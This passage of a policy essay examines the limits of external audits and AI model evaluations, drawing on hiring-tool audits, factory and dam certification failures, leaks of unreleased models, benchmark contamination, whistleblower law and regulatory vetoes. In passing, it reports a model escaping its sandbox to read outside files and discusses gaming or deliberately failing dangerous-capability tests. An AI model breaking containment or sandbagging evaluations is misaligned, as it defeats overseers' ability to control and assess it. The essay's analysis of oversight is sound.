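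Most audits also left out some applicants because nobody knew their race or sex. Suppose another 50 people of unknown sex applied in the example above. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If it had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumption about each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants.

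*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell whether any employer had broken the law, because each employer judges for itself whether it needs an audit. It needs one only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. A missing report might mean that the company uses no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or has hidden a bad result, so applicants can't safely treat it as either a good or a bad sign.

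The city's own checks also gave false assurance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had found one problem in 32 posted audits, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. However, 75% of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department, so a lack of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

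People can mistake silence for approval in frontier AI too, especially when a government does not publish its test results. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began only a limited preview of GPT-5.6, before the US government had finished a voluntary framework for safety evaluations. Forkast wrote that the government had "cleared" the model for public rollout that day under the framework. A reader could easily have concluded that the model had passed a safety test with a known standard.

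### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Twenty-two days earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). The human rights group ECCHR says RINA issued the certificate after a subcontractor audited the factory.

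Zaheer (2012) explained in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* that an SA8000 audit covers a company's policies, procedures and documentation. The certificate indicated that the Karachi factory met standards for health and safety, wages and working hours. But the Worker-Driven Social Responsibility Network lists barred windows, inadequate fire equipment and a lack of fire training among the problems the auditors missed. Workers told the *New York Times* that they had been forced to lie to auditors about their conditions. If so, the factory controlled some of the most important evidence.

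RINA (2018) maintained that the factory met the standard when audited, two months before the fire, but no longer did when the fire broke out. Some safety measures could have lapsed in that time. But workers also described pay far below the legal minimum, and many had reportedly never been registered as employees. Those problems probably began long before the audit.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) presents the argument that certification removed the incentive for the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, to make the factory safer. Nobody can know what KiK would have done without a certificate, but it would have been strongly tempted to rely on one. An international body set the standard, an accreditation agency supervised RINA, and RINA used a subcontractor. Everyone in this chain could assume that someone closer to the factory had checked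 it carefully.

A digital simulation by the research agency Forensic Architecture suggested that hundreds of workers might have survived the fire if somebody had identified and corrected the safety failures, according to Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire*. In 2018, survivors' and labour groups filed a complaint against RINA, the auditing firm. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have paid the workers' families and required it to improve its audits, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

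### The Brumadinho dam

Inspectors from the German company TÜV SÜD found serious weaknesses in a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil. The dam held tailings, the waste left from processing ore, at an iron mine run by Vale. TÜV SÜD still certified the dam as sound in 2018 and found that it met the minimum legal requirements for stability (Insurance Journal, 2019). The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, about four months after the final report, and killed more than 245 people.

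TÜV SÜD had examined the dam's stability, drainage and monitoring. It found cracks in drainage channels and made 17 recommendations, according to Engineering News' *Audit of burst Brazil dam found issues with drainage, monitoring*. It had also calculated what would happen if the waste liquefied, suddenly losing its strength and flowing like a liquid. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) gives a safety factor of 1.09 for this case, so the dam's estimated strength exceeded the load on it by only 9%. If the dam failed this way, all of it would collapse at once. TÜV SÜD recommended new instruments and a study of the foundation to learn more about what could trigger liquefaction. The company had therefore certified the dam before fully understanding the most dangerous way it could fail.

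After the collapse, TÜV SÜD said that its declaration described the dam's condition when the company sent it to Vale. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, said that nobody knew what had happened at the site since September. In Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019), he suggested that someone might have used heavy equipment nearby, which TÜV SÜD's report had warned against. Vale said it had followed the report's recommendations.

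This defence is weaker than RINA's. Vale's own expert panel concluded in a December 2019 report that the dam had been only marginally stable for most of its working life, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*. The main danger was therefore probably present when TÜV SÜD issued its declaration, and investigators alleged that the company had known of it. Fox News (2019), citing the BBC, reported that TÜV SÜD changed its certification method after acknowledging in internal emails that the dam was unlikely to pass.

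Vale had the full report, including its warnings, but people who knew only that an international inspection company had declared the dam stable had no reason to ask about a 9% margin.

### Do labels make people trust AI too much?

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether a quality label makes people trust an AI system more. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. One group got an AI adviser with no label. A second was told that TÜV, a well-known German certifier, had approved the AI's processes. A third was told that a mathematical proof had verified the AI's results. The fourth got a certified human adviser.

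| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no label | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| AI, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.25 |

The labels did not raise trust in the AI adviser. People invested slightly more with a labelled AI, but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.54). The only clear effect was that people who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the AI better, although they had learned very little about how it chose investments. Learning later whether the investment had made or lost money affected trust much more than any label.

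The money was imaginary, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. The descriptions also warned, for instance, that certification did not ensure that the AI worked correctly. Those warnings may have restrained trust, which would be encouraging for auditors who state the limits of their work.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and another in which a seal on shopping websites increased it. The closest evidence of overconfidence comes from Houston and Taylor's 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that covered a website's business and security practices but also raised shoppers' expectations of the site's products.

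These studies mostly concern consumers. A company that buys from a certified factory might skip its own inspection even if it doubts the certificate, because it could blame the certifier if something went wrong. A survey of trust would not detect this kind of false assurance.

### Keeping the benefit of a limited examination

Defenders of limited examinations can reply that such examinations still find real faults. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and disclosed it. New York's hiring audits have weaknesses, but 53% of them reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

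This is a good reason to keep examining, but it does not make a clean result more reliable. If a tester finds nothing after two days of restricted access to an early version of a model, the short time, the restrictions or the early version could explain the result. The aim should be to act on the faults found without relaxing precautions because the rest looked clean. In the earlier calculation of net benefit, that means reducing the extra harm from relaxed precautions without making detection less likely.

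A report can help by stating what its conclusion depends on:

| What to state | Example for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact model, filters and tools tested, and any known differences from the product on sale |
| Dates | Testing ran from 3 to 21 March; the developer last changed the model on 12 March |
| Access refused | The developer did not let the testers read the model's full reasoning |
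| Tests not run | No tests of biological misuse, and none of tasks longer than two hours |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the model mentioned being tested, and how the testers looked for awareness it did not mention |
| Events that void the conclusion | Further training, a weaker filter, access to new tools or a serious incident |

These details would have helped readers of the New York audits. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made comparison harder. The researchers recommend that a public agency keep every audit in one place.

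Brundage and colleagues propose that findings on frontier AI should expire automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would look for smaller changes between reviews. This works only if someone notices the change. TÜV SÜD warned Vale not to use heavy equipment on the dam, but after the collapse its chief executive did not know whether anyone had done so. An AI auditor could require the developer to report relevant changes and check some of them herself, for example by testing weekly whether the public product still has the same filters.

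The conditions must also be realistic. If every small update voided the conclusion, a report on a product that changes daily would almost never be valid, and customers would learn to ignore the expiry notices. The auditor could instead agree on a short set of tests to repeat after minor updates and save the full examination for new training or new tools. She could also insist that the developer include the version and date in the same sentence whenever it quotes her conclusion in an advertisement or launch announcement.

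## How access leaks information

An examination can leak information in three ways. A developer's secrets can get out through an observer. The developer can learn what a test contains and prepare its model to pass. Attackers can learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. A report that lists the attacks nobody tried also gives attackers ideas, though it helps customers judge a clean result.

### Secrets that leave through an observer

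In November 2024 OpenAI was letting hundreds of artists try Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November a group of them gave the public access to it and posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". They believed OpenAI wanted publicity from them more than criticism, and complained that it controlled which videos they could share (Goldman, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, 2024). OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary. It required artists only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private (The Decoder, *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work*, 2024).

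TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* reported that OpenAI shut off access to Sora after about three hours. OpenAI could do this because the artists had shared a connection to Sora, not the model's weights. Someone who copies the weights can keep using the model whatever the developer does. The artists leaked access deliberately because they felt that OpenAI was exploiting them for publicity. Other observers who have no accepted way to object may also leak deliberately.

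A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking, on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for Anthropic as a contractor. The group was still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

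Anthropic had offered Mythos to only about 40 companies. But David Lindner, a security executive, said thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and he thought a leak was bound to happen (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Neither case involved a government tester or an external auditor. Developers also leak secrets without outside help. Fortune first learned that Mythos existed after a security lapse exposed details of it in a public database. Still, a professional evaluator may know more that is worth stealing than an artist trying out a video tool. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them. Some kinds of technical access also let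 an evaluator work out a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them, as might a board observer with ties to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks are unlikely and that safeguards from other industries can probably keep the risk down.

### How the risk grows with the number of observers

Suppose ten observers each have a 2% chance of leaking a secret, independently of one another. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. With 50 observers, it is about 64%. With 2,000 people at partner companies, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking, it would be about 86%.

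In the earlier calculation of net benefit, a leak did 50 units of harm, so an 18% chance of one means about 9 units of expected harm. If the ten observers caught every danger and the company acted on half their findings, they would prevent only 5 units of harm. On these invented numbers, ten unprotected observers do more harm than good.

In practice, some observers are more likely to leak than others. If nine had a 1% chance of leaking and the tenth had an 11% chance, the average would still be 2%, and the overall risk would hardly change, at 19%. Excluding the riskiest observer would cut the overall risk to 9%, whereas excluding one of ten equally risky observers would cut it only to 17%. A developer therefore gains a lot from knowing which observer is most likely to leak.

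Observers' risks of a leak are also linked. Ten testers who keep their notes on one server could lose them all in a single break-in. If that were the only danger and had a 2% chance of happening, the chance of any leak would be 2%, compared with 18% for ten testers with independent 2% risks, but the break-in would expose all ten testers' notes. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern about Executive Order 14409, warning that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A break-in at a developer exposes one company's secrets, while a break-in at CAISI could expose information from the five companies it has agreements with.

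Observers can also influence each other. A grievance that leads one tester to leak may lead others to join in, as it did with Sora. And someone who is one of thousands who know a secret may be less careful with it, because a leak would be hard to trace to her.

### Test questions that reach the developer

A developer that has seen a test's questions can train its model on them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones. The research group Epoch AI faced this suspicion over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems it announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch AI did not disclose this publicly until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December.

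Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

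OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to The Decoder. In its account, Epoch AI does not suggest that OpenAI broke the promise, but other developers and the public had to trust that OpenAI kept it. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model and announcing the one that scores best.

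The 50 withheld solutions provide a partial check. If a model did much worse on those problems than on the other 250, that would suggest the answers had helped it. But with only 50 problems, a model that would solve 60% of both sets on average might easily show a gap of up to 15 percentage points by chance, so the check would catch only a large effect. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, since it had the questions.

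FrontierMath measures an ability that developers want to show off. But in a test of dangerous abilities, such as the US government's classified cyber benchmark, a developer that knew the questions might want its model to get them wrong.

Testers can unintentionally reveal their questions to a developer by running a test on its servers, because the questions pass through the developer's systems and may stay in its logs. A FrontierMath contractor, writing in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, thought companies were unlikely to search their logs for the questions. That may be enough assurance for a mathematics test, but a government that tests models with secret information about biological weapons has more to lose from a leak.

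### Findings that reach attackers before a repair

Researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing the details. Microsoft also runs a programme that gives some security companies advance warning so they can prepare defences for their customers. The Wire China (2025) reported that most members hear about a fix 24 hours before its release, and a few vetted companies hear up to two weeks before. Longer notice helps defenders prepare, but if someone leaks the details, attackers also have longer to exploit the flaw before the fix is released.

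In 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft warned members of the programme on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Microsoft released a fix on 8 July, but ProPublica reported that the company's own analysis found Chinese hackers exploiting SharePoint weaknesses as early as 7 July. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the warning to build an attack. The dates are consistent with this but do not prove it, since the hackers could have found the flaws themselves. Microsoft did not name a culprit.

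Microsoft restricted what it shares with companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Those companies used to receive sample attack code but now get only a general written description (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). A description is less useful to attackers, but defenders also lose a way to test their protection.

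A similar leak about an AI model could do less damage or more, depending on who runs the model. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repair it for everyone at once. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a leak would have had little time to cause harm. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and attackers could use a leaked finding for as long as people run that version.

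### What the protections hide from observers

A developer can keep its model on its own servers and let observers use it through an interface. Observers then cannot take the weights, and the developer can cut off access if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with Sora. But observers who see only a model's answers cannot study its internal activity, so they may miss abilities that ordinary questions do not reveal. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that let evaluators analyse some of the model's internals without being able to copy it. An interface that protects the developer's secrets can still expose the tester's questions to the developer, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests.

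For documents, the usual equivalent is a secure room where an auditor reads records under supervision and takes no copies. Companies do something similar during mergers, when a buyer needs to see confidential data before the deal is final. The room prevents bulk copying, but the auditor may not be able to run her own software on the records or show a puzzling page to a specialist elsewhere. If the developer can see which files she opens, it may also work out what she suspects.

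Splitting knowledge among several people limits how much any one of them can leak. If each of the ten observers in the earlier example held a different tenth of the secret, the chance of at least one leak would still be 18%, but each leak would expose only a tenth. If the parts were equally valuable, the expected loss would fall from about 9 units to 1. The drawback is that nobody sees all the parts, so conflicts between them can go unnoticed. For example, one auditor may read a worrying test result while another reads minutes in which managers told the board that all tests had gone well. A lead auditor with access to everything could spot the conflict, but a thief or a competitor would then have a strong reason to target her.

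Vetting can exclude people with a criminal record, a hostile employer or a large debt. It denies all access to those who fail and doesn't limit what other observers see. Safety evaluators are already scarce, so strict rules could leave too few people to do the work. Export controls may also prevent foreign specialists from seeing certain information. A developer that does its own vetting could also reject critics as security risks. Such vetting might have kept out the Sora artists, along with anyone else likely to complain.

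Some software can answer a question about confidential data without revealing the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of this by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. UK AISI had a secret set of biology questions, and Anthropic had a model whose weights it did not want to share. OpenMined put both inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation then took less than two hours.

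This protected both the model and the questions, which an ordinary interface does not do. But testers get only the results that the approved code produces. If a result looks strange, they cannot open the model to investigate, and they may need Anthropic's approval for each new test. This setup suits a fixed set of questions better than an open-ended search for weaknesses.

A developer can also log what observers do and give them accounts that expire. These measures make leaks easier to trace without hiding anything from observers, but they could also help the developer identify an auditor who reported it to a regulator.

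### Confidentiality agreements

Observers commonly sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements cannot make leaked information secret again, but they give observers a reason not to leak it. They are easy to write too broadly, so that they cover facts the public has good reason to know.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems for the FrontierMath test agreed to keep those problems confidential, which protected the test. But Epoch AI's own contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which kept readers from learning that OpenAI had paid for a test that would be used on its own models. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but many did not know. Epoch AI later said it should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement.

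Developers have also used contracts to discourage criticism. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in a public letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

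A developer has a good reason to forbid an auditor from publishing a working attack on its model, but a much weaker reason to forbid her from telling a regulator that the attack exists. A contract could ban publication but expressly allow her to tell the regulator. American securities rules already bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants Congress to adopt a similar rule for AI.

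### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement or protect people from retaliation for reporting a danger. Many were written with employees in mind and often do not cover outside observers.

| Jurisdiction | Who has protection | What they can report | Does it cover an outside auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees | Breaches of law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | No |
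| New York | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Probably, if she counts as a contractor |
| United States (federal) | Government employees; no AI-specific law for private workers as of August 2026 | For government employees, includes substantial and specific dangers to the public | Generally not, though a proposed amendment would cover contractors |
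| European Union | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers and shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if EU law governs the working relationship |

California's SB 53 protects all employees who report that a developer has broken the law, including by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If the catastrophic risk breaks no law, it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Such a risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's protections cover significant harm to even one person. It also criticises California for leaving out contractors and evaluation providers, since frontier developers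 often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models. A contractor who runs a test may therefore lack the protection given to the employee who commissioned it.

The penalties are small too. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, although a court could also award the whistleblower damages. Other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million.

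In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers and others with information to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity protects outside observers less than it protects employees of a large company, because only two or three outsiders may have seen the evidence.

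Federal whistleblower protection depends mainly on who employs the observer. The Whistleblower Protection Act could protect a CAISI tester who reports a serious danger, though secrecy laws may limit whom she can tell. It does not cover a private auditor who reports the same danger. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee if they had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect such warnings even if the company had broken no law. An amendment to the annual defence bill, proposed in June 2026, would extend similar protection to contractors.

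Europe's rules protect a wider range of people. Koivula and Koch explain that whistleblowers may reveal trade secrets if this is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. Whistleblowers can report to their company or to the authorities, and go public if neither responds adequately, normally within three months. A developer could release a model long before then, but whistleblowers need not wait if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The rules exclude some national security matters and don't protect people who report a danger that breaks no EU law. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the rules cover risks from models that a company uses only internally.

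Retaliation is hard to prove even with a good law. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections played no part and gave another reason, which she denied. European rules help someone in her position by making the employer prove that it did not retaliate. An auditing firm faces a less visible threat, because a developer can choose not to hire it again.

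## Giving observers a veto, or rights short of one

A developer can ignore an auditor's report and hire a different auditor next year. If the auditor could block the developer's next release, the developer would have to take her seriously, but its staff might tell her less. A law or contract can instead give an observer rights that make her harder to ignore, while leaving the decision to someone else.

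### Why a warning may not be enough

Outside testers often deliver bad news when a company least wants to hear it. By the last week before a launch, the developer has paid for the training, promised customers a date and perhaps seen a rival release something better. A flaw that an engineer could have fixed in a few days during the first month of testing could now stop the launch.

Even when nobody is racing to release a product, a respected observer's advice can be rejected. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. In aviation, that power belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted 1,396 recommendations from the NTSB to the FAA since 2000. Nearly 25% ended in action that the NTSB considered unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation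 after another crash. Another 187 were still open, and the NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to about a third of those.

This does not prove that the NTSB should have had a veto. The FAA has to weigh each recommendation against its cost and other ways to save lives, and some of its refusals may have been right. But where another crash followed, the FAA had received a warning in time and had not done enough. An AI developer has a stronger motive than the FAA to resist a warning, because it loses revenue if it delays.

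A veto can also help an observer get information. For example, OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, delayed launches just by asking for more data.

### What a veto can cost

The FAA can veto new aircraft designs, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows how an overseer with a veto can still fail. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. If they had described it accurately, the FAA might have required expensive simulator training for airline pilots. Prosecutors charged only one of the two men, and a jury acquitted him.

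Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts this loss of candour. But Boeing is only one case, and it might have told an adviser without power even less, since it would not have needed the adviser's approval.

The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft best. An AI regulator would face similar pressure to rely on the companies it oversees. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines an OpenAI policy blueprint of the same name. Khan points out that a credible government evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier developers, and so needs recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Developers would also help design the tests. Companies can also win over observers without a veto, but they gain more from winning over someone whose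 approval they need.

A regulator may also be slow to admit that it approved something dangerous. After the second 737 MAX crash on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, but the FAA waited until 13 March. The FAA said it had been waiting for evidence, which may be the whole explanation, but grounding the plane also cast doubt on the FAA's own approval. The NTSB does not approve aircraft, so it can criticise an approval without criticising itself. Congress strengthened the NTSB's independence in 1974 by cutting its ties to the Department of Transportation.

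Finally, a veto can hold up safe models. Lawmakers can set a deadline for the examiners, but examiners may then rush. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs against deadlines since the 1990s. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in those two months. Withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. The FDA also disputed the data.

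Some of these drawbacks depend on how long a veto lasts. Suppose a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, a two-week hold would do 2 and a year-long ban would do 40. If blocking the model would prevent all the harm it would do, the hold is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 2%, but the ban only when it is above 40%. A tester could therefore be allowed to impose a short hold on fairly weak evidence, while a court or regulator decides whether to extend it. A hold is still a veto while it lasts, and a developer that expects frequent holds may become more guarded.

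### Guaranteed time and scope

A tester may miss a serious flaw because the developer gave her too little time. Suppose a team needs 30 days on average to find a particular flaw, and has the same chance of finding it on each day it is still looking. The team would have a 6% chance of finding the flaw in two days, 63% in 30 days and 95% in 90 days. Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day maximum but no minimum, so the team could get 30 days and a 63% chance, or two days and a 6% chance.

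A guarantee of testing time would have to specify when that time starts. If it starts when the developer signs the agreement, the testers may lose the first two weeks to paperwork and faulty logins. It should start when they have working access to the version the developer intends to release, and an important change to that version should add time. A developer could reasonably object that it keeps improving its models until release. The agreement could require only a few repeat tests after small changes and add time only for new training or weaker safeguards.

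Time is of limited use to testers if the developer decides what they may examine. A right to set the scope of testing would let them choose their own tests, question staff and include models that only employees use. OpenAI's blueprint goes some way towards this by proposing that outside organisations certified by CAISI periodically assess the largest developers. The assessments would cover highly capable models in internal use, as well as security and monitoring.

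### A written reply to each finding

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has had a right to a reply for decades. Under 49 USC 1135, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation the board sends. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, propose a timetable for anything it will adopt, and give reasons for anything it refuses.

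The NTSB decides whether the response to a recommendation is good enough. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it follows each recommendation until it closes the file, which usually takes several years. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code also requires it to send Congress an annual list of the recommendations to the transport secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed with an unacceptable response, along with any explanation it received. A refusal therefore leaves a record that legislators and journalists can use, as InvestigateTV did.

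Most NTSB recommendations succeed. According to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the board has issued more than 15,682 since 1967 and closed 82% with an acceptable outcome. On 30 September 2025, 1,143 remained open. If the 82% covers every recommendation the board has issued, it closed roughly 1,700 in some other way, including after a refusal.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Figures this steady are probably running totals, which would hide a bad year. They also don't measure how long people waited for a change or how many of the refusals concerned the most important dangers. Because the transport secretary has to reply to every recommendation, there is no comparison group to show how much the duty to reply contributes to acceptance.

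The NTSB's advice produced quick results after a midair collision in 2025. On 29 January an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The board concluded that the design of the airspace posed an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations in March. The transport secretary acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

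The board finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the gaps. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that the Senate and House had each passed a bill in response, but had left for their August recess without agreeing on a joint version. The urgent recommendations probably succeeded because one official could act on them and 67 people had just died, whereas a tester who reports a danger before release has no accident to point to.

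The 90-day limit would be too slow for AI. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 only 84 days after it released Fable 5. A developer should instead have to answer every serious finding before it releases the model. The tester would not have a veto, because the developer could disagree with a finding and launch the same day. But a named executive would have to sign a document explaining why the developer disagreed, and a court or legislative committee could read it if the danger proved real. The rule would need a cut-off date for new findings, because a tester could otherwise delay a launch indefinitely by continuing to submit them.

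### Publication without the company's consent

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That July, Congress required mining companies to include their mines' safety records in the financial reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The federal mine-safety agency already posted these records online, but an investor who wanted a company's full record had to look up each mine separately.

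*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett, 2017) uses the new rule to study the effects of publicity. It compares mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. In the first group, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the second. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that companies had to give up some output to make their mines safer.

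The falls in citations and reported injuries support each other. Inspectors might have become more lenient, or managers might have begun to hide injuries, which companies report themselves, but it is less likely that both happened at once in the same group of mines. However, the researchers could not assign mines to the two groups at random, and the disaster may have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones.

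The results are encouraging for observers because the companies changed their behaviour when people who mattered to them could see the record more easily, even though there were no new inspections and no secrets were revealed. But federal inspectors could already fine a mine or order miners out of it, so the study shows the effect of publicity only where someone also has the power to enforce the rules.

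OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. That would be a large change from current American practice. Developers would also publish their own safety reports, leaving out material that could harm security or reveal trade secrets. Khan warns that these exceptions are broad enough to cover almost anything. She wants developers to file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and someone else to settle disputes over what they left out.

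The same referee could settle disputes over a tester's own report. The tester would send the report to the developer, which would have perhaps two weeks to object that a passage would help attackers. The referee could remove the passage but not the conclusion. This would prevent the developer from suppressing a bad result and the tester from accidentally publishing a working attack.

### Stopping rules agreed in advance

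Drug companies have long accepted advice from observers who have information the companies lack. In a large trial, some patients receive the new drug and others a placebo, and the doctors, patients and company managers normally do not know how the two groups are doing until the trial ends. A data monitoring committee, usually made up of outside doctors and statisticians, sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. FDA guidance from 2006 treats the committee as an adviser and leaves the decision to the trial's sponsor.

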